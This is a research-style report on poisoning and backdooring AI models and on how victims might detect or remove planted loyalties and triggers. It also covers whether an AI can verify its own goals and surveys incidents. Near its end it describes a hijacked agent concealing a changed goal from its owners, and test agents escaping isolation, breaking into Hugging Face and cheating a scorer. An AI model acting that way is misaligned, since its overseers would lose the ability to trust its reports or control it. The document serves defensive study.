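A victim that has already trained its model can question it to look for tampering. Lamerton and Roger tested this on three sizes of the open model Qwen-2.5, from 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. The models showed the planted loyalty to a politician about 70% of the time in new conversations that matched the planted conditions, and at most 2.5% of the time in similar conversations with the wrong conditions or a different politician.

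The auditors could not see the models' weights. They asked the models about hidden loyalties, wrote the beginning of a confession for them to continue, and had them write both sides of a conversation. None of the 1,350 answers from the three models revealed a loyalty when the auditors knew only that models can have secret loyalties, or when they knew the situation that activated the loyalty. When they knew the politician's name, the best result for any method on any model was five successes in 30 answers (17%).

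Petri, an automated auditor in which one model holds long conversations with another, also failed to distinguish loyal models from normal ones until it had both the name and the situation. Even then, the results were hard to interpret because the loyal behaviour appeared in 40% to 50% of conversations with the trained models, while similar behaviour appeared in 70% of conversations with the smallest model before any loyalty training.

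In principle, an auditor could test every plausible beneficiary in every plausible situation and compare each result with a control. Testing 50 politicians in 50 situations, with 20 conversations for each pair, would take 50,000 conversations. A large company could afford this, but it could find the loyalty only if its list included the right pair. The loyalties in this study were also very narrow, and one that affected more of the model's work would give testers more chances to notice it.

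The tampered models in the Phantom Transfer study were easier to detect. When the researchers asked them directly about their preferences, a judging model flagged a problem in every test, compared with 30% of tests on a clean model. The method was much less effective when the preference appeared only after a trigger.

### Looking inside the model

Auditors usually do better with access to the weights and training data. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. Three succeeded, and the one that failed could only query the model. One useful tool was a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's internal activity into features that people can often recognise. According to Lamerton and Roger, asking the model about its objective never worked under realistic conditions.

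Simple backdoors can leave clear internal traces. In 2024 Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained "sleeper agents", models that wrote safe code when the prompt stated one year and flawed code when it stated the next. Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues then used linear probes to detect this misbehavior. A probe multiplies each number in one layer of the model by a fixed weight and adds the results, and a high total signals that the model is about to misbehave. Lamerton and Roger caution that nobody knows whether probes work on models trained to evade them, and they did not test probes on their own loyal models.

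*ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) sets a harder task. The defender has the weights and knows which behaviour to look for, but has no training data and no clean model for comparison. The team built about 800 backdoored models from six open models of 1 to 70 billion parameters. When the trigger was present, the models might answer harmful requests, label dangerous requests as safe, or turn negative in tone.

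The simplest search was the most successful. The researchers added about 24,000 words or word fragments, one at a time, to some 150 test prompts and ranked them by how often the feared behaviour appeared. The planted trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack, and in the top three in 17. Three more sophisticated searches, which used the model's weights to work out how to change the input, never found the trigger, only inputs that would make the model misbehave even without a backdoor.

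The simple search had an unfair advantage, because the researchers always put the real trigger on the list. A defender who had to try every pair of those 24,000 fragments would have 576 million candidates to test. Some models were also so easy to manipulate that the trigger didn't stand out. In one, 97% of random fragments produced the feared behaviour. Hughes and colleagues could filter out many of these false positives by measuring how strongly each candidate suppressed the link between the model's weights and its normal behaviour.

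They also found that backdoors shifted scores on a truthfulness test by up to ten percentage points, and they suggest watching for such shifts. But they measured the shifts against a clean copy trained on the same data, which their defender doesn't have. In the most worrying attack in the set, the model's output turned negative whenever a certain public figure came up. This attack used no special trigger word, so a search through lists of fragments would miss it unless the defender already suspected that this person was the target.

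A theoretical result from October 2026 is more encouraging for victims of poisoning. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considers an attacker who teaches a model a secret rule for recognising triggers, using only labelled examples in the training data. The argument takes three steps:

1. If the backdoor works, the training program has learned from those examples to tell triggers from other inputs.
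2. A victim with equally many labelled examples can run the same program and learn the same rule.
3. So any rule that poisoning can plant is one the victim can recover, and a rule too hard for the victim to learn is also too hard to plant.

Kaneko checked this on four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. When the secret rule was easy to learn and training used 10,000 trigger examples, the backdoored models recognised new triggers with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defender's models with 85% to 93%. When the rule was chosen to be hard to learn, both sides did no better than chance. The result doesn't contradict the proofs of undetectable backdoors, because the attackers in those proofs tamper with the weights or the random numbers used in training. Kaneko's result also assumes that the victim has examples of the trigger, and getting them is usually the hard part.

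Draganov and colleagues suggest comparing a model's internal activity before and after fine-tuning. A developer that did the fine-tuning itself could keep the earlier copy to compare. But if the poison was already in the pretraining data, both copies would carry its effects.

### Cleaning a model without finding anything

A victim that can't find a backdoor might still try to remove it, most obviously by training the model further on good behaviour. The best-known failure of this approach involved the sleeper agents, whose backdoors survived when Hubinger and colleagues put them through standard safety training. Adversarial training, in which developers search for inputs that cause bad behaviour and train the model to behave well on them, sometimes taught the model to hide the backdoor better. If the search never finds the real trigger, the model can do well in training by learning to distinguish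 the trigger more sharply from other inputs.

Hughes and colleagues tried pruning, which deletes parts of the network in the hope that the backdoor occupies only a few of them. Removing half of certain components cut the success of attacks on the model's refusals from about 21% to between 7% and 10%, but the model kept only about three-quarters of its score on a general knowledge test. Against backdoors that changed the model's tone, the same pruning cut success from 46% to about 26%, with a similar loss of general knowledge. But when the researchers deleted 90% of the network, the tone attacks succeeded more often than before any pruning, even though the model's knowledge score had fallen to the level of random guessing.

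Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, take a different approach that comes with a proof. They compare it to washing your hands, which removes germs whether or not you can see any. The idea comes from older work on correcting faulty programs. Suppose a program adds numbers on a clock face with n hours and is wrong on a random 15% of its inputs. To find x + y, the user picks a random number u and has the program do three sums:

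(x + u) + (y − u) = x + y

A fault in the sum x + y no longer matters, because the user never gives the program that sum. All three sums are correct about 0.85³ = 61% of the time. If the user repeats the process with 101 different values of u and takes the majority answer, the chance of error falls to about 1%.

The bank with the untrusted loan model could do something similar if true credit scores were a linear function of the entries on the form, so that they changed at a steady rate along any straight line through the space of possible applications. To score an application that might contain a trigger, the bank would do the following:

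1. Pick two random applications that lie on a straight line with the real one.
2. Get their scores from the suspect model.
3. Extend the line to the real application and read off its score.
4. Repeat with other lines and take the median.

The attacker can't corrupt the model's outputs on many random applications without lowering its accuracy, which the bank can check. Most of the estimates are therefore sound, and the bank doesn't have to determine whether the model contains a backdoor.

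This protection requires a very accurate model, because extending a line magnifies small errors. For a form with 100 entries, the basic version of the theorem guarantees a corrected score within one point only if the model is accurate to 0.0005 points on nearly all applications. An improved version requires less accuracy if the noise in the true scores is harmless. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues also cover polynomials, where errors can grow much faster, and a class of yes-or-no functions that includes shallow decision trees. For that class, they can produce a whole clean model instead of correcting one answer at a time.

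None of this applies to large language models. The method needs a known mathematical structure in the true answers, such as an equation that gives the right answer to one input from the right answers to random others. Nobody has found such a structure for language. The researchers leave finding broader families of functions to later work.

### Judging one input at a time

A victim could also leave the model alone and check each input as it arrives. This is easier than declaring a whole model clean, because the defender has the possible trigger in hand. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study the problem as a game:

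1. The attacker chooses an honest yes-or-no classifier f from some class of functions, such as all networks of a given design.
2. Chance picks the trigger from the ordinary inputs.
3. The attacker chooses a second function from the class, f*, which gives the wrong answer on the trigger but disagrees with f on at most a fraction ε of inputs.
4. The defender gets either f with an ordinary input or f* with the trigger, and has to say which.

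The outcome depends on the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension of the class. This is the size of the largest set of inputs on which functions in the class can produce every possible pattern of yes-or-no answers. For example, the class of rules that approve a loan whenever income exceeds some threshold has a VC dimension of 1. A single applicant can be approved or refused, depending on the threshold, but no rule in the class can approve the poorer of two applicants and refuse the richer. More flexible classes have higher dimensions.

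Christiano and colleagues prove that a defender with unlimited computing power can win with near certainty exactly when ε is much smaller than 1/VC. The defender labels a random sample of inputs with the suspect model and trains a new model on that sample. If the sample is small enough, it will probably contain none of the inputs the attacker altered, so the new model learns only the honest behaviour. The defender trains many such models and takes a majority vote on the suspicious input. If the majority disagrees with the suspect model, the input is probably a trigger.

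For a class with a VC dimension of 1,000 and a backdoor that affects one input in a million, each sample would have about 200,000 inputs, and the proof bounds the defender's chance of error at about 1.5%. The guarantee would not cover a backdoor that affects one input in a hundred, because that is far too common.

The VC dimension of a large neural network is typically at least as large as its number of weights. For a model with a trillion weights, the guarantee would therefore cover only triggers rarer than about one input in a trillion. A long random password could be that rare, but the company name that triggered Hu and colleagues' agents would not be, especially inside that company. The theorem also applies to yes-or-no answers, not written text, and it assumes that the trigger is left to chance. A real attacker would choose the trigger, and the defence would fail if the attacker in the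 game could do the same.

Computing power is the larger obstacle. The general method takes exponential time, and Christiano and colleagues prove, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that no fast method can work for every program of practical size. Their proof relies on deliberately scrambled programs, which ordinary training is unlikely to produce. Fast methods exist for some simpler models. A decision tree, for example, reaches its answer through a chain of yes-or-no questions. A rarely triggered backdoor has to be at the end of an unusually long chain, so the defender only needs to measure the chain's length. Nobody has found an equivalent check for neural networks.

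### What training records would add

Data provenance is a record of where each piece of training data came from and what happened to it afterwards. It can help even when the data looks harmless. In the Phantom Transfer study, most of the answers passed every content filter. Banerjee and Aarne suggest logging the source of each artificial example, which would let a developer discard all of those answers once it distrusted the model that wrote them.

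With good records, a developer could also search for the source by elimination, although there seems to be no published test of this on a real training set. Suppose a developer fine-tuned a model on data from 64 suppliers and later noticed that it favoured a competitor. The developer could retrain on half of the suppliers' data, see whether the bias returned, and keep halving the suspects. If only one supplier was responsible, six rounds would identify it. This is practical for fine-tuning but probably too expensive for pretraining, and it works only if the developer has noticed the behaviour and can measure it. It is also little help with text from anonymous web users, because the records can't link that text to a supplier.

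Theoretical work also suggests that access to a model's training could help a victim find or remove tampering. Kaneko's recovery method needs labelled examples of the trigger. A stored training set would contain the examples the attacker used, but the victim would have to identify them. Christiano and colleagues note that someone with the key used to build their scrambled program could easily detect its trigger. They suggest that access to the whole training process might likewise reveal a trigger hidden in the finished model.

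All of this depends on the kind of tamper-proof record that Forethought favours, which would have to cover the random numbers used in training as well as the data.

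## Can an AI verify that its own goals are intact?

An AI can check that its weights match an earlier record if it can trust both the record and the machine doing the check. It can't establish by itself that the recorded weights were sound, or that it wants what its developers meant it to want. Its reports about itself are also poor evidence. When a researcher disturbed the internal activity of two of Anthropic's most capable models in 2025, the models noticed and named the disturbance only about 20% of the time.

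### Why an agent would care

An agent is more likely to achieve most goals if it keeps them. *The basic AI drives* (Omohundro, 2008) therefore concludes that almost all sufficiently advanced systems will protect their goals from modification. Omohundro's *AGI-08 Talk* (2009) gives the example of an agent that loves books until a malicious arsonist gives it the goal of burning them. After the change, the agent would work against everything it values now, so its current goal gives it a reason to prevent the change.

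Omohundro allows three exceptions. An agent's goal might refer to its own stored goal, or the goal might take up so much memory that the agent benefits from deleting part of it. An agent might also give itself a desire to retaliate, even at its own expense, and reveal this to deter others. The last exception could matter between rivals, because an agent might have changed its goals on purpose.

Omohundro expected advanced systems to write out their goals as a utility function, a formula that scores outcomes. Such a system could compare the formula with a stored copy. Today's language models contain no such formula, and whatever goals they have lie somewhere in the weights. Checking them involves three separate questions:

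- Are these the weights that someone recorded earlier?
- Were the recorded weights sound?
- Do they produce the goals that the developers intended?

### What a hash can settle

A cryptographic hash shows only whether two sets of weights match. It is a checksum designed so that nobody can feasibly construct a different file with the same result. SHA-256, a common method, reduces a file of any size to 256 bits, and altering a single weight changes about half of them. Hashing a model with a trillion weights, stored at 2 bytes each, would take about 17 minutes on a computer that processes 2 gigabytes a second.

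In the chip-buying example, a hash would not have helped. The owners retrain their system every month and would record a new hash each time, so the version trained on false purchase records would match its stored hash. The hash also leaves out the agent's saved notes and standing instructions unless the owners hash those too.

An attacker can also defeat the comparison by replacing both the weights and the recorded hash so that they match. An attacker who controls the computer can make the checking program print the expected hash without reading the file, or keep a clean file on the disk while running other weights in memory.

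Hardware attestation makes it harder to fake the check. A chip in the computer holds a signing key that no software can read. The chip hashes each piece of software as the computer loads it and signs the results, so the owner can check them remotely against a list of expected hashes. But the owner has to trust the chip's maker and whoever keeps the list, which is a problem for a country that buys its chips from a rival.

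An AI that checks itself must also use the weights under suspicion to process the result. A backdoored model could therefore report a match even when the result is a mismatch.

### The compiler that hid its own compromise

Programmers met the same regress decades ago. A compiler translates the source code that people write into a binary, the machine instructions that a computer runs. Thompson (1984), in *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, described how to corrupt one without leaving a trace in any source code:

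1. Alter the compiler's source so that, whenever it compiles the program that checks passwords, it adds a secret password that works for every user.
2. Add a second alteration, so that whenever the compiler compiles its own source, it inserts both alterations into the new compiler.
3. Compile this source once, install the resulting binary, and put the original clean source back.

Anyone who later compiles the clean source with the installed compiler gets another corrupted compiler, though an inspector could read every line of that source and find nothing wrong. Thompson concluded that "You can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself." He warned that an attacker could do the same in microcode, the lowest level of a processor's instructions, where it would be almost impossible to detect, and this warning also applies to attestation chips.

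Accounts differ on whether anyone caught Thompson's own trial of the attack. Wheeler (2010) writes in *Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* that Thompson used it against another group at Bell Labs, which never detected it. *Trusting Trust*, a set of programming notes, reports that someone noticed the compiler growing by one byte each time it compiled itself. If the notes are right, a mistake in the hidden code exposed the attack.

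A model that filters its successor's training data, writes its examples and grades its answers is much like Thompson's compiler. If the model is corrupted, it could pass the corruption on even though every document that people inspect looks harmless.

### A second compiler, or a second AI

Wheeler's answer to Thompson is to bring in a second compiler. Call the suspect binary A, its published source s, and the second compiler T. After confirming that A reproduces itself when it compiles s, the tester does the following:

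1. Compile s with T. The result, B, should do the same job as A, although its machine code will differ because a different compiler produced it.
2. Compile s again, this time with B, to get C.
3. Compare C with A, bit by bit.

If s really is A's source, A and B translate code by the same rules, so they must turn s into the same binary. A turns s into A, so B must too, and C will equal A. If A contains something that isn't in s, C will differ from A. The tester doesn't use A for either compilation, so A can't interfere with them.

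T can even contain malicious code, as long as that code doesn't affect the result in the same way as A's would. Wheeler suggests making such a match unlikely by choosing a compiler that another team wrote, preferably before A existed, and running it on a different kind of computer. He demonstrated the method on a small compiler called tcc.

The method shows only that the source and the binary correspond, so it can't detect malicious code that is in the source itself. Wheeler also describes a "pop-up" attack, in which the attacker adds malicious code to one version of the source and removes it from the next. If the bad version compiled the next compiler, that compiler is still corrupt, so an inspector has to check every version.

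Applying this to AI is an extrapolation. A model's closest equivalent to source code is the complete record of its training, including the data and its order, the software and the random numbers. An independent party could repeat the training with its own software and compare the weights. That could expose a swapped file or sabotaged training software, but poisoned data would produce the same poisoned model. The comparison has to be exact, and training rarely repeats exactly. Wheeler warns that showing that small differences are harmless is extremely difficult when an adversary may have put them there.

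A second AI could inspect the weights with less work. *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* (2026) gave a language model a one-page summary of how an update had changed a small model. When the update had changed all the weights, the reviewer found the kind of backdoor the method was designed to detect, but it found none in a LoRA add-on. *Graph Metanetworks for Transformer Based Language Models* (2026) trained networks to detect whether someone had fine-tuned a model and which weights had changed. They made half as many errors as earlier networks of this type in locating the changes, though only in small models built for the test. Detecting a change would help an agent whose weights should have stayed the same, but not one whose owners retrain it every month.

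The second AI must also be independent of the first. Models from different companies learn from much of the same web text, and some train on one another's answers, so one attack could reach both AIs. Wheeler's preference for an older compiler suggests keeping a model whose training ended before the suspected attack, though it would probably be less capable than the model it checks.

### What Löb's and Rice's theorems forbid

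Two theorems can seem to rule out self-verification altogether. Löb's theorem concerns systems that prove statements from axioms. Write □φ for "this system can prove φ". The theorem is:

if the system proves (□φ → φ), then it proves φ

The part in brackets expresses self-trust, meaning that if the system can prove φ, then φ is true. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) concludes that a proof system can trust itself about a statement only when it can already prove it. By the theorem, a system that trusted itself about every statement, including 1 = 2, would prove 1 = 2, so its proofs would be worthless.

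In 2013 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff applied this to an AI that builds its own successor. Suppose the AI will switch on the successor only after proving that the successor will act well, and the successor acts only on what it can prove. The AI must then prove that whatever the successor proves is true. If both use the same axioms, Löb's theorem prevents this proof. LessWrong's *Tiling Agents* calls this problem the Löbian obstacle.

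Several papers propose ways around this obstacle. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) suggests letting the second agent prove theorems but not act, which for a self-modifying machine could mean limiting which parts of its code it may rewrite. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) offers two logics of knowledge and belief in which the obstacle doesn't arise. In *Understanding Trust* (2025), Demski, Hsia and Rapoport credit Stuart Armstrong with noticing that the obstacle doesn't apply to agents that reason with probabilities, and they sketch conditions under which such agents would keep their properties over time.

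So the theorem rules out a blanket proof, from an agent's own axioms, that all its proofs are sound. An agent can still check a particular proof, compare hashes, or conclude that it is 99% likely to be sound. A blanket proof would be poor evidence anyway, because an inconsistent system can prove anything, including its own soundness. It would also cover only the agent's reasoning, and an agent with bad goals, like the book-burner, may reason perfectly.

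Rice's theorem, from 1953, applies to any property of what programs do that some programs have and others don't. No checking program can correctly decide, for every possible program, whether that program has the property.

Suppose a checker could always tell whether a program would ever order a book-burning. For any program P, we could write a new program that runs P in isolation and orders a book-burning if P finishes. The checker's answer for the new program would then tell us whether P ever finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can determine this for every P, so the checker can't exist.

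The theorem allows a checker that handles many programs correctly and returns "unknown" for the rest. It also doesn't apply to a language model with a limit on the length of its prompts and answers. Such a model always stops, so a checker could in principle try every prompt. With 100,000 possible tokens and prompts of 1,000 tokens, there are 100,000^1,000 = 10^5,000 prompts, too many to try in practice. The proofs about undetectable backdoors are a better guide to what a real inspector can do, because they take computing time into account.

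### Can models describe what they were trained to do?

Models have some knowledge of what training has done to them. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) cites a 2025 study in which Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models to make risky choices. The models could describe this tendency when asked.

Backdoors are harder for a model to report. In *From Poisoned to Aware*, Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2025) attribute this to the "reversal curse", meaning that a model that learns to misbehave after a trigger doesn't thereby learn to infer the trigger from the misbehaviour. When they asked two backdoored models of 7 and 8 billion parameters to guess their own triggers, both scored zero. After they trained the models on the same examples in reverse, the best of 200 guesses overlapped with the true trigger by only 2% in one model and 4% in the other.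 Betley and colleagues had reported better results with larger models and simpler backdoors.

Shen and colleagues did much better with reinforcement learning. The model proposed triggers, a program tested them, and training rewarded those that produced the bad behaviour. The model suddenly became able to name the real trigger, within a few training steps. The researchers could then train against the backdoor, which cut the attacks' success by an average of 73%. They describe the model's ability to name its trigger as self-awareness, but the model may partly have learned to search well. The method also requires the defender to know what kind of misbehaviour to reward.

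In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a LoRA add-on that makes a model describe its own hidden behaviours. They planted known behaviours in hundreds of copies of one model and trained a single add-on to make each copy state its own. They then tested it on AuditBench, a set of 56 models that have hidden behaviours and were trained not to confess them. Given ten guesses, an AI investigator using the add-on identified the behaviour 59% of the time, compared with 53% using the next-best tool.

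The add-on worked less well on a model with many hidden behaviours that served one aim, exploiting flaws in the system that scored its answers. With the add-on, the model reported 16 of 52 behaviours, up from 2, but it never reported the aim.

The add-on's accuracy also depended on when the researchers planted the hidden behaviour. For two behaviours, it produced a correct description 22% and 26% of the time when they planted the behaviour after training the add-on, but 8% and 10% of the time when the behaviour was already in the model on which they built it. If an owner's pretraining data was poisoned, the behaviour would already be in the model.

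### Can models notice a change as it happens?

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) tested whether Claude models can detect interference with their internal activity. Lindsey recorded a model's activity in response to a word such as "bread" and subtracted its average activity for other words, which left a pattern representing bread. He added this pattern to the model's activity during an unrelated conversation, told the model that someone might have injected a thought, and asked whether it detected one.

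Most attempts at detection failed even at the best settings. When Lindsey asked Claude Opus 4.1 whether it was experiencing anything unusual, without explaining that a concept might be injected, just 2 of 50 answers suggested awareness of the injected concept. This test is closer to a real attack, because an attacker would not announce the tampering.

In another experiment, Lindsey inserted the word "bread" into the model's answer, and the model called it an accident. When he also injected the pattern for "bread" into the model's earlier activity, the model accepted the word as intentional. An attacker with that much access might therefore be able to make a model treat a planted action as its own choice, though Lindsey did not test this.

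Detection also depends on how the researchers ask. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) greatly improved one model's detection by giving it a document on how a model might sense an earlier injection. The same document made a different model less accurate. The first model did about as well when the researchers falsely told it that they had changed its weights, so it apparently couldn't tell what kind of change they had made.

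*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) traced part of the problem to internal features that push the model to answer "no" by default. Removing the model's tendency to refuse requests made it detect far more injections. Lederman and Mahowald found that models often detected an injection without identifying the injected concept. For one model, 75% of the wrong answers were "apple".

Two studies of open models were more discouraging. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (Ferrara, 2026) compared real alterations with sham runs in which nothing had changed. The models' answers did not distinguish the two, but simple probes of two models' internal activity did, with 75% and 96% accuracy, so the information was present in those models but missing from their answers. *Sleight of Word Benchmark* (Cetoli, 2026) replaced the word "the" with an unrelated word every time a model wrote it. Most answers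 became incoherent or fixated on the odd word. When models did comment on it, they usually blamed a typing error, a joke of their own or the user's question.

| Study | Models | How often they noticed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lindsey | Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | About 20%, naming the concept too | None in 100 trials |
| Pearson-Vogel and colleagues | Qwen, 32 billion parameters | 0.3%, or 39.9% with the document | 0.2%, or 0.8% with the document |
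| *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* | Gemma 3, 27 billion | 10.8%, or 63.8% without refusals | None, or 7.3% without refusals |
| Lederman and Mahowald | Qwen3, 235 billion | 3.6% to 53.9%, depending on the layer | None in 30 trials |
| Ferrara | Eight models, 0.5 to 15 billion | No better than chance | As common as correct detections |
| Cetoli | 19 models, about 2 to 72 billion | Under 0.1% said a word had been switched | Not reported |

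Ferrara's models were smaller than the others that received injections, which may explain part of the difference. But Lindsey found no strong link between capability and performance among the Claude models below the top two.

In all these experiments, researchers briefly disturbed a model's activity without changing its weights, so the model had normal activity to compare with the disturbance. A model retrained on poisoned data lacks that comparison, because the altered activity is now its normal activity. The rates in the table are therefore probably too optimistic for a poisoned model.

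### Unable to notice, or unwilling to report

A degraded agent may be unable to notice the damage because it has to judge itself with the faculty that the attacker damaged. If the owners of the chip-buying system asked whether it waited too long, it would answer no, relying on the judgement it had learned from the false records. But its goal would still be to get good deals for its owners, so they could expect it to hand over its records, cooperate with tests and accept a return to an earlier version.

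A hijacked agent may notice that its goal has changed but have no reason to report it. By Omohundro's argument, it now has a reason to protect the new goal, including from its owners. It would do best to answer as an intact agent would, so its assurance that its goals are intact is almost no evidence that they are. An admission that they have changed would be more informative, since few intact agents would make one.

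An outside observer can't always tell whether a model is hiding a loyalty or is unaware of it. Lamerton and Roger's secretly loyal models revealed nothing to auditors who did not know whom the models served, and their answers are consistent with either explanation.

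## Has anyone tried this against AI systems yet?

People have tried to corrupt AI systems, but most of the known attempts come from individual researchers and activists, and none has clearly had a lasting effect. There seems to be no public case of a state, a company or an AI secretly changing the goals or abilities of a rival's model. In July 2026, AI agents under test attacked outside computer systems without anyone telling them to, and one planned to hijack other coding agents.

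### Did planted text weaken DeepSeek R1?

Banerjee and Aarne write that attacks on the integrity of AI are "already occurring in the wild", citing an incident from early 2025. A security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator had published a collection of jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safety rules) on the code-sharing site GitHub. A prompt that mentioned Pliny by name then got R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, to drop its safeguards. *Poison in the Pipeline* (Figueroa and Pliny the Liberator, 2025) concludes that DeepSeek had trained R1 on the collection.

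Their main evidence is that the prompt worked without an internet connection, which R1 might otherwise have used to look the jailbreaks up. The Stack, a technology news site, reported a similar attack by Pliny on Alibaba's Qwen 2.5-Max. In that case, however, Pliny said the model had found the planted text through its search tool, which would make the attack a prompt injection rather than data poisoning.

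An offline test rules out search as the explanation, but not everything else. R1 could have learned about Pliny from news stories and social media, and answered in the way the prompt suggested. The prompt might also have worked with an invented name in place of Pliny's. Figueroa and Pliny don't report trying that, and they had no version of R1 trained without the collection for comparison. They cite no confirmation from DeepSeek, and one of them wrote the planted text. Banerjee and Aarne call the incident a successful backdoor, but they cite only this account. The collection may well have influenced R1, but the evidence doesn't establish that it did.

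If it did, the attack still achieved much less than a secret loyalty would. It helped anyone who knew the prompt get past R1's safeguards, but gave Pliny no influence over R1's answers to everyone else.

### Poison Fountain

Poison Fountain is an open attempt to damage AI companies' models. Futurism reported the project's launch in January 2026 and quoted its website, which describes machine intelligence as "a threat to the human species". Futurism also reported that the project's members work for major American AI companies, but that claim comes from a single source who spoke to another news site, The Register.

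Website owners who take part redirect AI crawlers, the programs that collect web pages for training, to a service that generates new corrupted text or code for every request. In *Anti-AI in the Wild*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) collected 2,000 of these responses, checked a sample of 322 by hand, and found made-up facts, broken logic or similar defects in 68% of the sample. One sports report named a baseball team that doesn't exist.

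Graf and colleagues had only simulated planting text on the web. Zhang and colleagues searched the Common Crawl archives for January to June 2026 for real poisoned text and found 14 Poison Fountain documents, all from the developer's own feed. AI companies' crawlers may have collected more, but the companies don't publish what they collect.

Zhang and colleagues then ran the service's output, along with ordinary unfiltered web pages and source code, through four public filtering pipelines.

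| Pipeline | Material | Poison Fountain output kept | Ordinary material kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| DCLM-baseline | Text | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| FineWeb | Text | 13.0% | 8.7% |
| C4 | Text | 50.8% | 15.3% |
| StarCoder2 | Code | 93.6% | 95.0% |

Poisoned text passed the filters more often than ordinary web pages in two pipelines because only 28% of the ordinary pages were in English. When the filters removed poisoned text, it was mostly because of a formatting trait that real technical documentation shares, not because of the text's errors. The poisoned code passed almost as often as genuine code, although two-thirds of the code samples the team checked were defective. But StarCoder2 takes its code from public repositories, not web pages, so someone would first have to upload the poisoned code to a repository.

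Zhang and colleagues did not train a model on any of this material, so they can't tell whether it does damage. The laboratory experiments on poisoning give some reason to doubt that it does. The 250 documents that planted a simple backdoor all taught the same response to the same trigger, whereas Poison Fountain's errors have no trigger and vary between documents. Those errors would probably have to make up a large share of the training data to make a model noticeably worse. The project also depends heavily on its developer, who wrote more than half of the posts in its Reddit forum.

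### False web pages and spoiled answers

Several reports of "poisoned" chatbots probably involve live search rather than training. Schneier, in *Poisoning AI Training Data*, quotes a journalist who spent 20 minutes writing a web page that falsely ranked reporters by how well they ate hot dogs. Google's Gemini app repeated the claim within 24 hours. Developers take months to train and release a model, so the app almost certainly found the page by searching. AdNews' *Poison groups are 'lobotomising' AI systems* (2026) describes a Reddit group with 46,000 followers that got DuckDuckGo's AI search summary to state that Donald Trump had died of rabies.

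The same uncertainty applies to state-linked propaganda. In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, reported that ten leading chatbots had repeated false claims from a network of pro-Russian sites called Pravda in about a third of its tests. Academic researchers later tested four chatbots and found a rate of about 5%, with the chatbots mostly citing the network on subjects that better sources had hardly covered. NewsGuard had asked about falsehoods it already knew the network was spreading, which may explain much of the gap. Neither test could show that the propaganda had changed a model's weights. Asking the same questions with search switched off would help to show whether the false answers came from search or from training. A company could stop those that came from search by blocking the sites, but it might have to retrain the model to stop those that came from training.

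A company that suspects rivals of training on its model's answers has a motive to spoil those answers. In 2025 Yash Savani and colleagues described a method called antidistillation sampling, which changes a model's choice of words so that its answers remain useful to customers but make poor training material. It worked in laboratory tests, though it made the answers somewhat less accurate. There seems to be no public evidence that a company has damaged a rival's model this way. It would be an unusual attack, because a rival could avoid it by not copying the answers.

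### A proposal to poison adversaries' military AI

Governments are unlikely to announce that they are poisoning a rival's AI, but at least one military lawyer has recommended it. In the Lieber Institute's *Data Poisoning as a Covert Weapon* (2025), Major Aaron Conti of the US Army urges the United States to corrupt the data that adversaries such as China and Russia use for military AI, so that an enemy drone, for example, might misidentify American vehicles. Conti wrote in a personal capacity, and the article is not evidence that the United States has done this.

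The legal argument has three parts:

1. Title 50 of the US Code allows covert action, meaning attempts to influence political, economic or military conditions abroad without acknowledging the American role. The president must approve each operation in a formal finding, and Congress must receive notice of it.
2. Conti argues that poisoning a foreign military's AI fits this definition, and that Defense Department rules allow its intelligence units to take part in such operations below the level of armed conflict.
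3. The law of armed conflict doesn't bind these operations in peacetime, but Conti wants planners to follow its principles anyway. They should attack only military systems, design any trigger to work only in clearly defined military situations, and act only for a concrete military advantage.

The argument is almost entirely about American law. Conti doesn't discuss whether poisoning another state's systems in peacetime would violate that state's sovereignty, which the target would probably claim. The restraint Conti recommends would also be hard to practise with public data, since anyone might train on it, including American companies. Conti's preferred method, a compromised engineer inside the adversary's programme, avoids this problem, but Conti also rates it the most difficult and the riskiest.

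Conti acknowledges that the United States would be especially vulnerable to retaliation because it relies on open-source, commercial and foreign data. If a corrupted system killed civilians, the adversary might also blame the United States. One benefit Conti expects is that enemy commanders will lose trust in their AI and return to slower human decisions. But they would do so only if they suspected a fault, and that suspicion might lead them to find the tampering.

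### OpenAI's models at Hugging Face

In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the activity to an unreleased research model. OpenAI had given its agents ExploitGym, a hacking test with 898 tasks. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of them, and some agents that got stuck looked for answers elsewhere.

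The agents were supposed to work alone, but they found a way to leave one another messages and reach the internet. Greenblatt (2026), reporting on an independent investigation by the research groups METR and Redwood Research, counted about 1,200 agents using the message board over a week, 700 of which joined the attack on Hugging Face. They ran code on dozens of the company's servers and took a limited amount of private data. They later gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters.

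The agents wanted to pass the test. Many already had the right answer but believed the scoring program would also check how they had found it. It did not, so the break-in did not help them. A Hugging Face employee who helped write the company's technical review told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Nothing in OpenAI's account suggests the agents tried to corrupt a rival's model. But Hugging Face hosts models and data that developers build on, and an intruder with similar access and a different aim might have been able to poison some of that material.

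OpenAI found that complicated forms of cheating had become more common during a training run that contributed to the research model, and that the training had rewarded them. No attacker planted this behaviour, but the agents' cheating helped shape the weights of a later model.

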